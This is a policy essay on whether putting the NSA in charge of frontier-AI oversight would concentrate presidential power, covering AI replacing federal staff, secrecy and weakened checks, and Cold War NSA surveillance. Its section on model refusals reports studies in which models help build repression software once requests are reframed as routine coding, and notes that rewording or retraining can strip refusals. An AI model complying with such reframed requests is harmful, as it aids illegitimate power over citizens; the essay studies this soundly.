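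Automation has spread quickly, but most of it is mundane. The government's April 2026 inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch, 1,818 of them in operation or in trials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). Its concern is that an automated bureaucracy will be harder for a president to remove, which is nearly the opposite of Rozenshtein's fear. Both concerns could be right, but about different offices. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to "come for the federal workforce" eventually, under this administration or another, and call for research on what that would do to the rule of law.

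### How far testing is from an AI workforce

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA far less than this. To replace thousands of employees with AI, a government needs years of access to a model, enough computing power to run many copies of it all day, connections to the databases and payment systems where the work happens, and legal authority for the AI's decisions. A team that tests a model's hacking skills for 30 days doesn't need or gain any of these.

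A government that wants an AI workforce doesn't need early access to frontier models either. Rozenshtein says that today's tools are enough for all five mechanisms. DOGE used Llama 2, an open model that was far from the frontier by 2025 and that Meta could not have stopped the government from using. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems that have enabled authoritarian practices under different kinds of government, traces the problem to features such as excessive reliance on automation, the pooling of huge amounts of data, and gaps in regulation. It finds that these features do not depend on accurate or advanced AI.

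This evidence weakens the critics' case as much as it supports it. It makes the danger of an automated executive more realistic and immediate, but it also shows that the danger does not depend on which agency oversees AI. A president could build most of Rozenshtein's system with purchased or open models even if the Commerce Department did all the testing. An agency that led oversight would at most learn slightly earlier what the newest models can do.

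Hacking is the exception. A small team can have large effects by attacking a computer network, and a newer model can determine whether the team gets in. Such operations needed few people even before AI, so automation removes fewer people who might object, but it might let the same 50 people attack many more targets. A security agency also already has the legal authority, targets and infrastructure for this work, which a civilian testing centre lacks. The critics' second premise is therefore more plausible for covert hacking than for running a government, although the NSA's known work with Mythos has concerned foreign networks and the Pentagon's own.

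### Rivals and the single-project debate

Exclusive access to an AI model gives an advantage only until competitors catch up, and that rarely takes long. Dean Ball, a former White House official who worked on AI policy, wrote in June 2026 that competitors match a frontier model within a few months of its release, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Ball was writing about revenue, but the point applies to power as well. A bank attacked with the newest model can soon defend itself with one that is nearly as good.

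A short lead could still be decisive if the holder used it for something irreversible, and competition can close the gap only if there are several developers. This is the subject of an older debate about whether Western countries should merge their most advanced AI work into one project.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) analyses what would change if only one organisation in the West were building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The case for merging is that Western companies would no longer race each other and cut corners on safety, and that one well-funded project might be harder for China to steal from. Forethought doubts how much either would help. Good regulation could also slow a race between companies, and competition sometimes pushes them to check each other's systems and publish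 safety research. A single project would be a more tempting target for spies. It might also prompt China to merge its projects and speed up, so the effect on the race between the two countries could go either way.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing in it, such as a secret loyalty in a model. It would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Forethought concludes, with much uncertainty, that a single project would probably be net bad because of the concentration of power, and that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. Safeguards could help, such as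 letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but the project could drop them once it had enough power, whereas a company with competitors can't simply decide to stop competing.

If the NSA led testing, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others would still train their own models, keep their own experts and compete with each other, so most of the checks Forethought describes would remain. Two of its concerns about a single AI project would still apply, though less strongly. If officials and developers share strong models only with trusted partners, the public gets less access, much as it would under a single project. Every participating developer would also deal with the same few officials, who would know more about all the competing models than any one developer did.

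### Whether the models would refuse

If AI replaces people who could refuse an order, the AI might refuse it instead. Anthropic intends its Claude models to do so. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports that Anthropic's published constitution, which sets out how the models should behave, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and tells it not to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways" even if Anthropic asks.

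*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 American and Chinese models refused 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 23.6% of the requests in which the user would gain power by taking it from others. They refused 13.8% of such requests when the loser was one person and 41.3% when it was a whole society. They were also more likely to refuse requests set in government and requests from a user who claimed to be an AI agent. The finding about AI agents could matter in a workforce where AI systems give each other tasks.

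A model that refuses 41% of the time is a weaker check than a thousand employees who each refuse 1% of the time, as the arithmetic assumed, because the employees decide separately, while a thousand copies of a model, trained the same way, make close to a single decision. If an order relied entirely on such a model, it would go through 59% of the time, about as often as with 50 employees. An official could also choose a more compliant model, since the average refusal rate in the study ranged from about 1% to 35% depending on the model. If a request failed, the official could reword it, and wording that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. These figures are only a rough guide to what a government would encounter, because the researchers sent each request once, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off.

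In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall gave five models 138 scenarios drawn from historical authoritarian methods, such as building a system to identify protest organisers. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Hall then presented the requests as ordinary programming work, asking the models to fix a bug or add a feature in software that was plainly built for repression. All five complied almost every time, and one repaired the database of a social credit system without comment. A government that wanted such software would ask for it this way as a matter of course, since programmers normally get their work in small pieces.

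Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reported that Anthropic trained and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the scenarios, and that the model's results had improved. But Hall wrote that a powerful official or the head of an AI company will always be able to get around a model's guardrails. An agency that holds the model weights could train the refusals away, and one with only hosted access might negotiate a special version. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that some models it builds for specialised uses don't fully fit the document. If those include models for security agencies, the promise about illegitimate power may not apply to the customers for whom it matters most.

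Refusals can also serve the state. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models with requests that were identical except for the country concerned. Chinese-developed models refused far more often when the political activity took place in China than when it took place abroad or in a fictional country. They were more likely to refuse requests for help organising people than requests that only expressed opinions, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier findings on Chinese censorship, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses collective action. The experiments can't show that regulation caused the pattern, because the models also differ in training data and design. But they do show that a model can refuse citizens who want to organise, so a high refusal rate alone doesn't show whose power the refusals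 limit.

There is also a serious argument that models should not refuse officials at all, and Hall gives both sides. A request to help with "citizen engagement scoring" could be routine administration or the start of a system of repression, and a model often can't tell which. If a company's model turns such requests down, a private firm is overruling an elected government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that complaint about Anthropic's contract terms, accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Yet counting the people an order must pass through gives some reason to want the veto. They include the developer's staff when the developer hosts the model, but not when an agency takes the weights.

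### Rivalry inside the government

Some defenders of putting a security agency in charge argue that rivalry between agencies would limit its power. Commerce, for example, fought the intelligence agencies over testing in May 2026, and in June its export controls cut off some NSA analysts' access to Mythos 5. An NSA that tried to use its position to dominate the rest of the government would meet resistance from the Treasury, the Pentagon's civilian leaders and the White House staff.

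But those agencies all answer to the president, so their rivalry limits the NSA far more than it limits the president. The disputes of May and June ended when the White House picked a winner or changed its mind. Rivalry still helps indirectly, because officials who lose a dispute often talk to reporters, and much of what the public knows about these disputes came from such officials. Rozenshtein's model of the president's preferences would weaken even this indirect check, because it would settle many disputes before anyone at the agencies could argue.

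### Power over companies

Officials can gain power from frontier models just by deciding who gets them, even if they automate nothing. *Just Security* calls this way of governing the "Chokepoint State", in which officials control something others need, such as a permit, grant or export licence, and use it to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. It compares the June order to the administration's offer of privileged federal funding to universities that accepted its terms. The day after the order, one law firm advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners.

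The Center for American Progress suggests that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Officials could also secretly demand changes to a model's answers on political subjects before allowing its release. These examples are hypothetical, and the organisation accepts that the government may sometimes have good reason to restrict a model. They are plausible mainly because nobody outside the government could check whether such things were happening. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are" for release and that the administration didn't seem to know either.

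This route requires much less than the AI workforce does, and it already works. But it is a weaker argument against putting the NSA in charge, because other departments hold the strongest tools. For example, Commerce imposed its June export controls with "about 90 minutes' notice", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. A civilian agency that led oversight using the same secret criteria would give a president much the same leverage.

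### The power that companies would keep

Weak government oversight leaves the power of frontier models with a few companies, which have their own models before anyone else does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes two ways this could threaten an elected government. The government could come to depend on a company's systems for critical operations, giving the company political power it hadn't planned to gain. Or a small group inside a company could deliberately use its internal models to seize power. Ball, who was joining OpenAI when he argued against a government monopoly on frontier AI, also told Robert Wiblin that he worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies reach valuations of $50 trillion.

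A president already commands the army, prosecutors and police, so a president who abused AI would be misusing existing powers. A company would have to build or take such powers, against a state that could raid its offices and cut off its electricity. But voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Company staff can leave for a competitor, and recent staff complaints have reached the press. However, a company that automates its own research loses potential objectors, just as a government does when it automates its work.

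The comparison therefore supports overseeing companies, but it doesn't support the June 2026 system very well. Apollo describes a danger from models that developers keep to themselves, and the order's 30-day window doesn't cover those models. The order also doesn't clearly take power away from the companies. *Just Security* expects it to strengthen both the White House and the leading developers, since those developers help write the framework and could use their standing as trusted partners to keep smaller competitors out.

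Oversight that reached companies' internal models would do more to prevent a corporate seizure of power, but it would also widen the overseeing agency's lead over the public in access to AI. To stop a company from misusing its best model, an agency has to see that model, and inspecting it well may require nearly the same access as using it. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) offers a partial remedy, proposing that the executive should need congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Officials could still inspect models without that approval.

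## How secrecy weakens the checks on the executive

Congress, the courts, inspectors general, the press, and members of the public who request records can all stop or expose a bad decision by the executive branch. The critics' third premise is that all of these checks work less well when a security agency leads AI oversight. The 2026 system allows a fair test of this premise because officials have kept two parts of it secret for different reasons. The NSA's benchmark and the threshold for a covered frontier model are classified, so an official who leaks them risks prison. The framework for sharing models with the government is unclassified, but the White House has declined to publish it.

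### Who knows what

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and sent in edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited in Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the finished text with invited companies. The Morning Dispatch's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that know the details. Companies, researchers, policymakers and allied governments outside the process have to guess at them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A White House official defended the secrecy in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying officials would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The framework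 was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open.

Parts of the framework leaked almost immediately. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief by a legal advocacy group, summarises the press reports. The framework reportedly covers only closed-source models whose advanced abilities might endanger national security, but it does not clearly define what counts as advanced or as a danger. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict access by the company's own employees. The logs could help an investigator find out whether testers had used a model for something other than testing, if the investigator could get them.

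The government keeps the threshold for covering a model much more secret, sharing it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the criteria, and that the public will not get to comment on those criteria as it usually does on federal standards. A company could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning why, and nobody outside the government could check whether a competitor's similar model got the same treatment. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that regulators of drugs and cars, by contrast, publish criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

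Officials could protect the tests with less secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that they could keep their hacking tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers would know whether they faced a review. Publishing the screen would probably do little to compromise the tests, since knowing that a model is large enough for review does not help a company or a spy pass them.

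### Congress

The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president can limit notice to the party leaders in both chambers and the two senior members of each intelligence committee, eight people in all. Members briefed this way generally cannot discuss the briefing with their staff, ask an outside expert about it or tell voters about their concerns.

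In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or lawyers, he could not fully evaluate the programme. He could do little with the letter beyond keeping a sealed copy. A briefing on how the NSA scores AI models would put most members of Congress in the same position.

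Model testing is not a covert action, though, so each full committee can ask for the benchmark. But the June order does not require officials to volunteer anything. Hickok notes that it does not require unclassified summary reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies on Congress's behalf.

On 4 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its oversight of frontier models. Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, led the effort, and Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, signed. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Warner's office, reproduces the letter, which contains nine requests. The senators asked what standards are used to judge a model a national security risk, what legal authority there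 is for restricting one, and which agencies and officials decide, including the role of the NSA. They asked what notice and appeal a company gets and whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking. They also asked about any changes to a model that officials had demanded from a developer, formally or informally, and how the government was recording those demands.

Warner is one of the eight people who receive the most restricted briefings, yet he signed a letter asking who makes the decisions. He may still have been briefed. The senators asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, so they may have wanted officials to commit publicly to things the senators had already heard in private. They sent the letter to the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce and to three White House officials, but not to the secretary of war or the NSA director, whose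 judgment the order relies on.

They asked for an answer within 30 days. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September more than two dozen organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, also asked the White House to publish the framework. By 6 October it was still unreleased, and two Democratic senators were asking about industry's influence on it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A letter was the strongest tool these senators had, because the majority party controls hearings and subpoenas. A determined majority could get far more, so part of the failure was political and unrelated to classification.

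### Courts

The government can ask a judge to exclude evidence, or even dismiss a case, on the ground that state secrets would otherwise be exposed. The Supreme Court set out this privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a B-29 crash sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report because the plane had carried secret equipment, and the Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. About half a century later, a victim's daughter obtained the declassified report, which described serious maintenance failures and contained almost nothing about the equipment.

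Courts also defer to the executive on who may see secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could check whether the Navy had followed its own procedures but could not review the reasons for the denial. Anyone who wanted to challenge the NSA's threshold, such as a developer's lawyer or an outside expert witness, would need a clearance from the branch of government they were challenging. The executive can also revoke clearances, as the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, did in August 2025 to 37 current and former officials, including Vinh Nguyen, a senior NSA data scientist and an expert on AI. The deference has limits, however, and in 2025 federal judges struck down orders suspending the clearances of lawyers at several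 firms because they found that the president was retaliating against the firms over clients they had represented.

People who suspect that the government is watching them face a different obstacle, standing, which is the rule that plaintiffs must show an actual or imminent injury. The leading case is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a 2008 law that allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, because they regularly spoke to the sort of people it was likely to target. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue. In the majority's account, the plaintiffs would be injured only if the government

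1. decided to target their foreign contacts,
2. used the 2008 law and not some other power to do it,
3. got the surveillance court's approval,
4. succeeded in intercepting the contacts' communications, and
5. caught the plaintiffs' own conversations among them.

The majority called this chain too speculative and demanded an injury that was "certainly impending". It also refused to count the money the plaintiffs had spent to avoid surveillance, such as airfare to talk with people abroad in person. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that the interception was as likely as most things that common sense tells people will happen. The plaintiffs could not prove more, because the list of targets was secret. Three months later Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked for the NSA, leaked a court order for the phone records of Verizon customers. An appeals court then allowed the American Civil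 Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, to sue.

The same rule would apply to AI. Suppose an American believed that NSA staff were using an unreleased model to search people's communications, including hers. She could not sue without evidence of the search, and that evidence would be in a classified log.

A company whose model the government holds back can show what it lost, but it has difficulty finding a law that the government broke. The June order creates no enforceable rights. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), courts normally review an agency's decision only if it is final and has legal consequences. The NSA could argue that calling a model "covered" has no legal consequences because participation in the framework is voluntary. A company that expected export controls to follow would disagree, but it might not want to sue officials who will judge its next model.

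Moving the lead to Commerce would not necessarily help the company, because Commerce's main tool, export controls, is about as well shielded from judicial review as the NSA's label. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, it cited an undisclosed national security concern, and the two sides negotiated out of public view for 18 days, according to the senators. Anthropic could still have argued that the restriction was unconstitutional or exceeded Commerce's powers, but those cases are harder to win.

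### Freedom-of-information law

Hickok argues that the public cannot use freedom-of-information requests to get the benchmark's criteria or results. That is probably right, but the Freedom of Information Act still applies to the rest of the system, since an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Under the act, anyone can request federal records and a judge can order their release, with exemptions that include properly classified material.

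The NSA has an extra exemption under a 1959 statute, which provides that no law requires the agency to disclose its functions or information about its activities, even if the records are unclassified. In 2010 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, asked the NSA for its communications with Google after Chinese hackers had broken into the company. The agency refused to confirm or deny that any such records existed, and a federal appeals court upheld that response in 2012. Records of the NSA's dealings with AI developers would presumably get the same protection. Commerce has an exemption for information about export licences, but none that covers all its activities.

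On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked Commerce, the Treasury and two White House offices, but not the NSA, for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director replied within ten days, and it said its limited resources would delay a substantive answer. On 1 September the group sued, as it announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and produce the records by 30 September. It argued that legislators and businesses were already making decisions that depended on rules they couldn't see.

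Courts do sometimes enforce the act against security agencies. In May 2026 Judge Beryl Howell ordered the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments to respond faster to the Democratic National Committee's requests for records about possible deployments of federal agents at polling stations. The departments had to start releasing 500 pages a month for each request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Ordered to Fulfill DNC’s Records Inquiry* (2026). The committee had sued in March, so it took two months to get a schedule, but the order shows that being part of the Defense Department does not exempt an agency from the act.

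Records held by the president's closest advisers are harder to get. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover them, and the public cannot request them under the Presidential Records Act until at least five years after the president leaves office. Even then, they are available only if officials kept them. In May 2026 a judge ordered the White House Office and the National Security Council to comply with the records act, after American Oversight accused the administration of evading it (*Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act*, 2026). Decisions about AI therefore become less visible when they move from an agency, whether the NSA or Commerce, to the president's own staff.

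### Inspectors general and the press

Inspectors general work inside federal agencies, auditing them and investigating misconduct. Classification hinders them less than it hinders people outside the government, because they have clearances and can demand documents. But the Inspector General Act lets the secretary of defense stop the department's inspector general from pursuing an inquiry that touches on intelligence or operational plans, if the secretary considers this necessary for national security. The secretary must explain the decision to Congress. Most civilian department heads have no such power, though the Treasury secretary has a similar one. Inspectors general also depend on employees to report problems.

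Reporters depend even more on officials who give them information. Officials who give them classified information can go to prison under the Espionage Act of 1917, while an official who describes an unclassified document risks little more than losing their job. This may help explain why one half of the 2026 system became public and the other did not. Axios published the main points of the unclassified framework on the day of the company briefing, but the classified threshold had still not come out more than two months later. Far fewer people knew the threshold, so the threat of prosecution may not be the whole explanation.

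The risks for reporters and their sources have also grown. In April 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, withdrew a rule that had largely protected reporters from subpoenas in leak investigations. That October most major news organisations gave up their Pentagon press passes rather than accept new restrictions on reporting. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of a *Washington Post* reporter, Hannah Natanson, while investigating a contractor accused of mishandling classified material.

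### The double black box

Overseers who have access to classified information may still not understand the AI systems that security agencies use. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has worked on national security in the White House Counsel's Office, describes this problem in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). National security agencies are one black box, because the public can't see what they do and relies on committees, judges, inspectors general and government lawyers to monitor them on its behalf. Many AI systems are another, because even their makers often can't explain why a system gave a particular answer.

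A democracy expects its officials to obey the law, do their jobs competently, give reasons for their decisions and answer for the results, and Deeks worries about what happens to these standards. An intelligence analyst who recommends a target can explain the recommendation to a lawyer or a committee. If a model recommends the target, the analyst may know only that the model has been right before. The agency's leaders may know no more, so even an honest agency could fail to give Congress a proper explanation.

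Her argument mostly concerns agencies that use AI. The June order adds a difficulty because the NSA also judges AI, and its judgments depend on technical choices that are easy to overlook. Suppose the classified benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, and a model counts as covered if it solves 60. If testers give a model ten minutes per task, it might have a 55% chance of solving each one, and it would reach 60 less than one time in five. If they give the same model an hour per task and better software tools, its chance on each might rise to 65%, and it would reach 60 nearly nine times in ten. A senator who learns that a model scored 62 against a threshold of 60 can't tell whether the model is dangerous or the testers gave it a lot of time, and wouldn't know to ask about the testing conditions.

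Officials could use such choices to help one company or hurt another without falsifying any results. Well-meaning testers could also make mistakes that few people would be in a position to notice. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Morning Dispatch that the public can't scrutinise the quality or relevance of the government's benchmarks. Deeks's argument implies that many people who are allowed to see the benchmarks couldn't scrutinise them either. In a small example from June, Senator Warner repeated what the NSA director had told him about Mythos, and an official then said that Warner had misunderstood.

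A civilian agency would also have trouble understanding the AI models it tests, since the results of a Commerce Department test also depend on time limits and software tools. But Commerce could publish its methods, and university researchers could then rerun the tests and find mistakes. That advantage disappears if Commerce keeps its results secret, and the administration has asked the department's testing centre to stop publishing reports on the models it assesses.

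### The case that security agencies are watched more closely

Defenders of a security lead have a good answer to much of this. Intelligence agencies work in secret and have abused their powers before, so Congress gave them overseers that no ordinary department has. The intelligence committees have staff who work only on overseeing these agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on surveillance applications. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is independent and can see classified records, reviews counterterrorism programmes. The board's detailed 2014 report, which gave the NSA's bulk collection of phone records more scrutiny than most civilian programmes ever get, found no adequate legal basis for the collection.

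Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, where he withdrew legal opinions that had approved brutal interrogations. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that the presidency after 11 September 2001 was unusually accountable for a wartime presidency. The CIA's inspector general investigated the agency's interrogation programme, and the Supreme Court ruled against the president over the detainees at Guantánamo Bay. Lawyers throughout the government reviewed military operations, and advocacy groups used freedom-of-information suits to obtain more than 100,000 pages on the treatment of prisoners. Reporters disclosed secret prisons and warrantless surveillance. Goldsmith thinks these pressures forced changes in policy, which helps explain why Barack Obama kept so much of what George W. Bush had started.

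Snowden's leak a year later complicates the argument. The surveillance court and the intelligence committees had known about the phone records programme for years and had let it continue, under an interpretation of the law that an appeals court rejected in 2015. They were informed, as their job required, but they heard almost entirely from the government's side. Their record suggests that they are better at catching officials who break the rules than at questioning rules they have agreed on with officials in secret. An NSA threshold would be one of these secretly agreed rules.

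Most of these bodies also have little to do with testing AI models.

| Overseer | Usual work | Reach over the testing of models |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Budgets and programmes of the spy agencies | Can ask for the benchmark and the threshold |
| Surveillance court | Applications to collect communications | None, unless officials use a model in surveillance that needs its approval |
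| Defense Department and NSA inspectors general | Audits and misconduct | Can examine the testing, though the secretary of defense can block some inquiries |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes and related information sharing | Little, since the June order concerns hacking |

None of them has the job of deciding whether the NSA treated two developers alike, though unequal treatment is the kind of complaint a company or its customers would be most likely to have.

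### The overseers since January 2025

Goldsmith's argument depends on overseers who can act against a president's wishes. Within days of returning to office, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left the board with one member, but it needs three to open new projects or issue formal reports. In May 2025, District Judge Reggie Walton ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

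Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Judge Ana Reyes held in September 2025 that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because he could have given notice and dismissed them again. The offices continued to work after the dismissals. In December 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of planned air strikes over Signal, a commercial messaging app, and that this could have endangered American pilots. But inspectors general who want to keep their jobs now know that a president can dismiss them illegally and that a court may not reinstate them.

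The intelligence committees still have their legal powers, but Democrats in particular have had trouble using them. In September 2025 the Pentagon cancelled a visit by Warner to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, after the activist Laura Loomer attacked the plan online. In October the administration briefed only Republican senators on the legal basis for its strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs. That month Hegseth also ordered Pentagon staff to clear their contacts with Congress through a central office. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so an agency employee who thought the benchmark was flawed would find it harder to tell a committee informally.

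The surveillance court is the hardest oversight body for a president to weaken, because its members are federal judges with life tenure whom the chief justice assigns to the court. But it is also the only one with no authority over AI testing.

The president can dismiss Commerce's inspector general too, so its overseers are no safer. The advantage of a civilian lead is that a determined outsider could find out more later. A judge can order the Treasury or Commerce to release an unclassified framework, and a new committee chair could read it aloud at a hearing. But a judge would usually defer to the executive's decision to classify the NSA's threshold. The Senate has a procedure for releasing classified information over a president's objection, but has almost never tried to use it.

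## When security agencies have spied on their own citizens

The critics' fourth premise is that security agencies can turn their tools on citizens. American agencies did so on a large scale during the Cold War. We know the details because a Senate committee led by Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, obtained many of their files in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) covers the Army, the FBI, the CIA and the tax authorities as well as the NSA. Two more NSA programmes, begun after 11 September 2001, show how well the reforms of the 1970s held up.

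### Telegrams and watch lists

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram that passed through the United States. The Army wanted to keep reading foreign governments' messages after the war, so in August 1945 it sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies for copies. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* reports that an official at ITT refused, but Western Union agreed. The Army's men then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that failed to cooperate. ITT agreed, as did RCA. The companies' lawyers had all advised against it, but the executives were willing to go ahead if the attorney general would protect the companies from the consequences.

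In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal promised ITT and RCA that the government would not prosecute them, but warned that he could not bind his successors. His office tried to change the law in 1948. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment behind closed doors, but the Defense Department did not want a public debate, and the amendment went no further. The NSA took over the operation, codenamed SHAMROCK, in 1952, and it continued until 1975 without the change in law. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, knew of no president after Harry Truman who had been aware of it.

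The programme's stated purpose was to collect foreign governments' coded telegrams, and at first people sorted the messages by hand. In the early 1960s RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape. By 1964 the NSA could search the tapes by computer, including for the names of particular Americans. The agency never told the companies what it did with their customers' telegrams, and they never asked. In the last years of the programme, NSA analysts read about 150,000 messages a month.

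The names came from watch lists that other agencies sent to the NSA. In the early 1960s, these lists mainly concerned travel to Cuba and threats to the president. In October 1967 the Army's intelligence chief, General William Yarborough, asked the NSA whether foreign governments were influencing American peace and Black Power groups. A senior NSA official later called the request unprecedented. Over the next six years the agencies put about 1,200 Americans on a watch list for this purpose, and the NSA sent about 2,000 reports on intercepted messages. The committee found no evidence that foreigners had significantly supported or controlled the protesters. Most of the messages were personal or concerned public events, such as a peace concert.

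In 1969 the NSA gave the programme a charter and a codename, MINARET. The charter covered Americans whose activities might lead to "civil disturbances", whether or not they had a foreign connection, and required staff to hide the agency's role in the programme. According to an internal history that the NSA declassified in 2013, the people it watched included Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and two senators, Howard Baker and Frank Church.

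The NSA also helped other agencies do things they could not legally do themselves. In 1970 federal narcotics agents believed that dealers were arranging shipments from public telephones in New York's Grand Central Station. They concluded they could not lawfully tap the phones, so they asked the NSA to monitor the international circuits that carried the calls. Those circuits also carried calls between South America and cities all over the United States. The CIA helped for a few months, until its general counsel warned that the interception might be illegal. The NSA stopped in June 1973.

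Court rulings helped to end MINARET, although the courts did not know about it. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups. The next year, prosecutors dropped a case against members of a group on the watch list rather than explain how the NSA had intercepted the defendants' messages. The agency's new director, General Lew Allen, suspended the reports, and in October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson told him that the programme's legality was questionable. It ended that autumn, two years before the public learned of it. The Church Committee noted that no statute prevented the NSA from starting again.

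SHAMROCK lasted until May 1975, when the Church Committee was already at work. Snider recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that the committee assigned him and one colleague to investigate the NSA. The agency at first offered to brief only the committee's two senior senators on SHAMROCK, and objected when Church decided to describe it in public. In March 1976, when the final report was about to go to press, the NSA disclosed that a junior employee had been holding a file on the programme.

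### The Army's files

Presidents sent federal troops into several American cities during the riots of the 1960s, and the Army wanted to know in advance where it might have to go next. Its intelligence branch began collecting information on anyone active in places where disorder seemed possible. Agents attended a priests' conference on birth control, and a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because they thought a local dissident might be there. A history of the Army's domestic role, quoted by Free Government Information, describes files on people's finances, psychiatric records and sex lives.

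Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that the programme had about 1,500 agents and files on at least 100,000 Americans. The Church Committee also estimated 100,000. The agent figure is less certain, since Outlook India's *Close Encounters of the Lower Tech Kind* attributes it to an unpublished dissertation by Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain.

Pyle had also exposed the programme, in a magazine article in January 1970. *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* (Baskir, 1974) gives an account of what followed by the chief counsel to the Senate subcommittee that investigated. The Army's top lawyer answered worried members of Congress with a long, reassuring letter, and most of them dropped the matter. But he had relied on what officers told him, and during an inspection he found computers that he had assured Congress did not exist.

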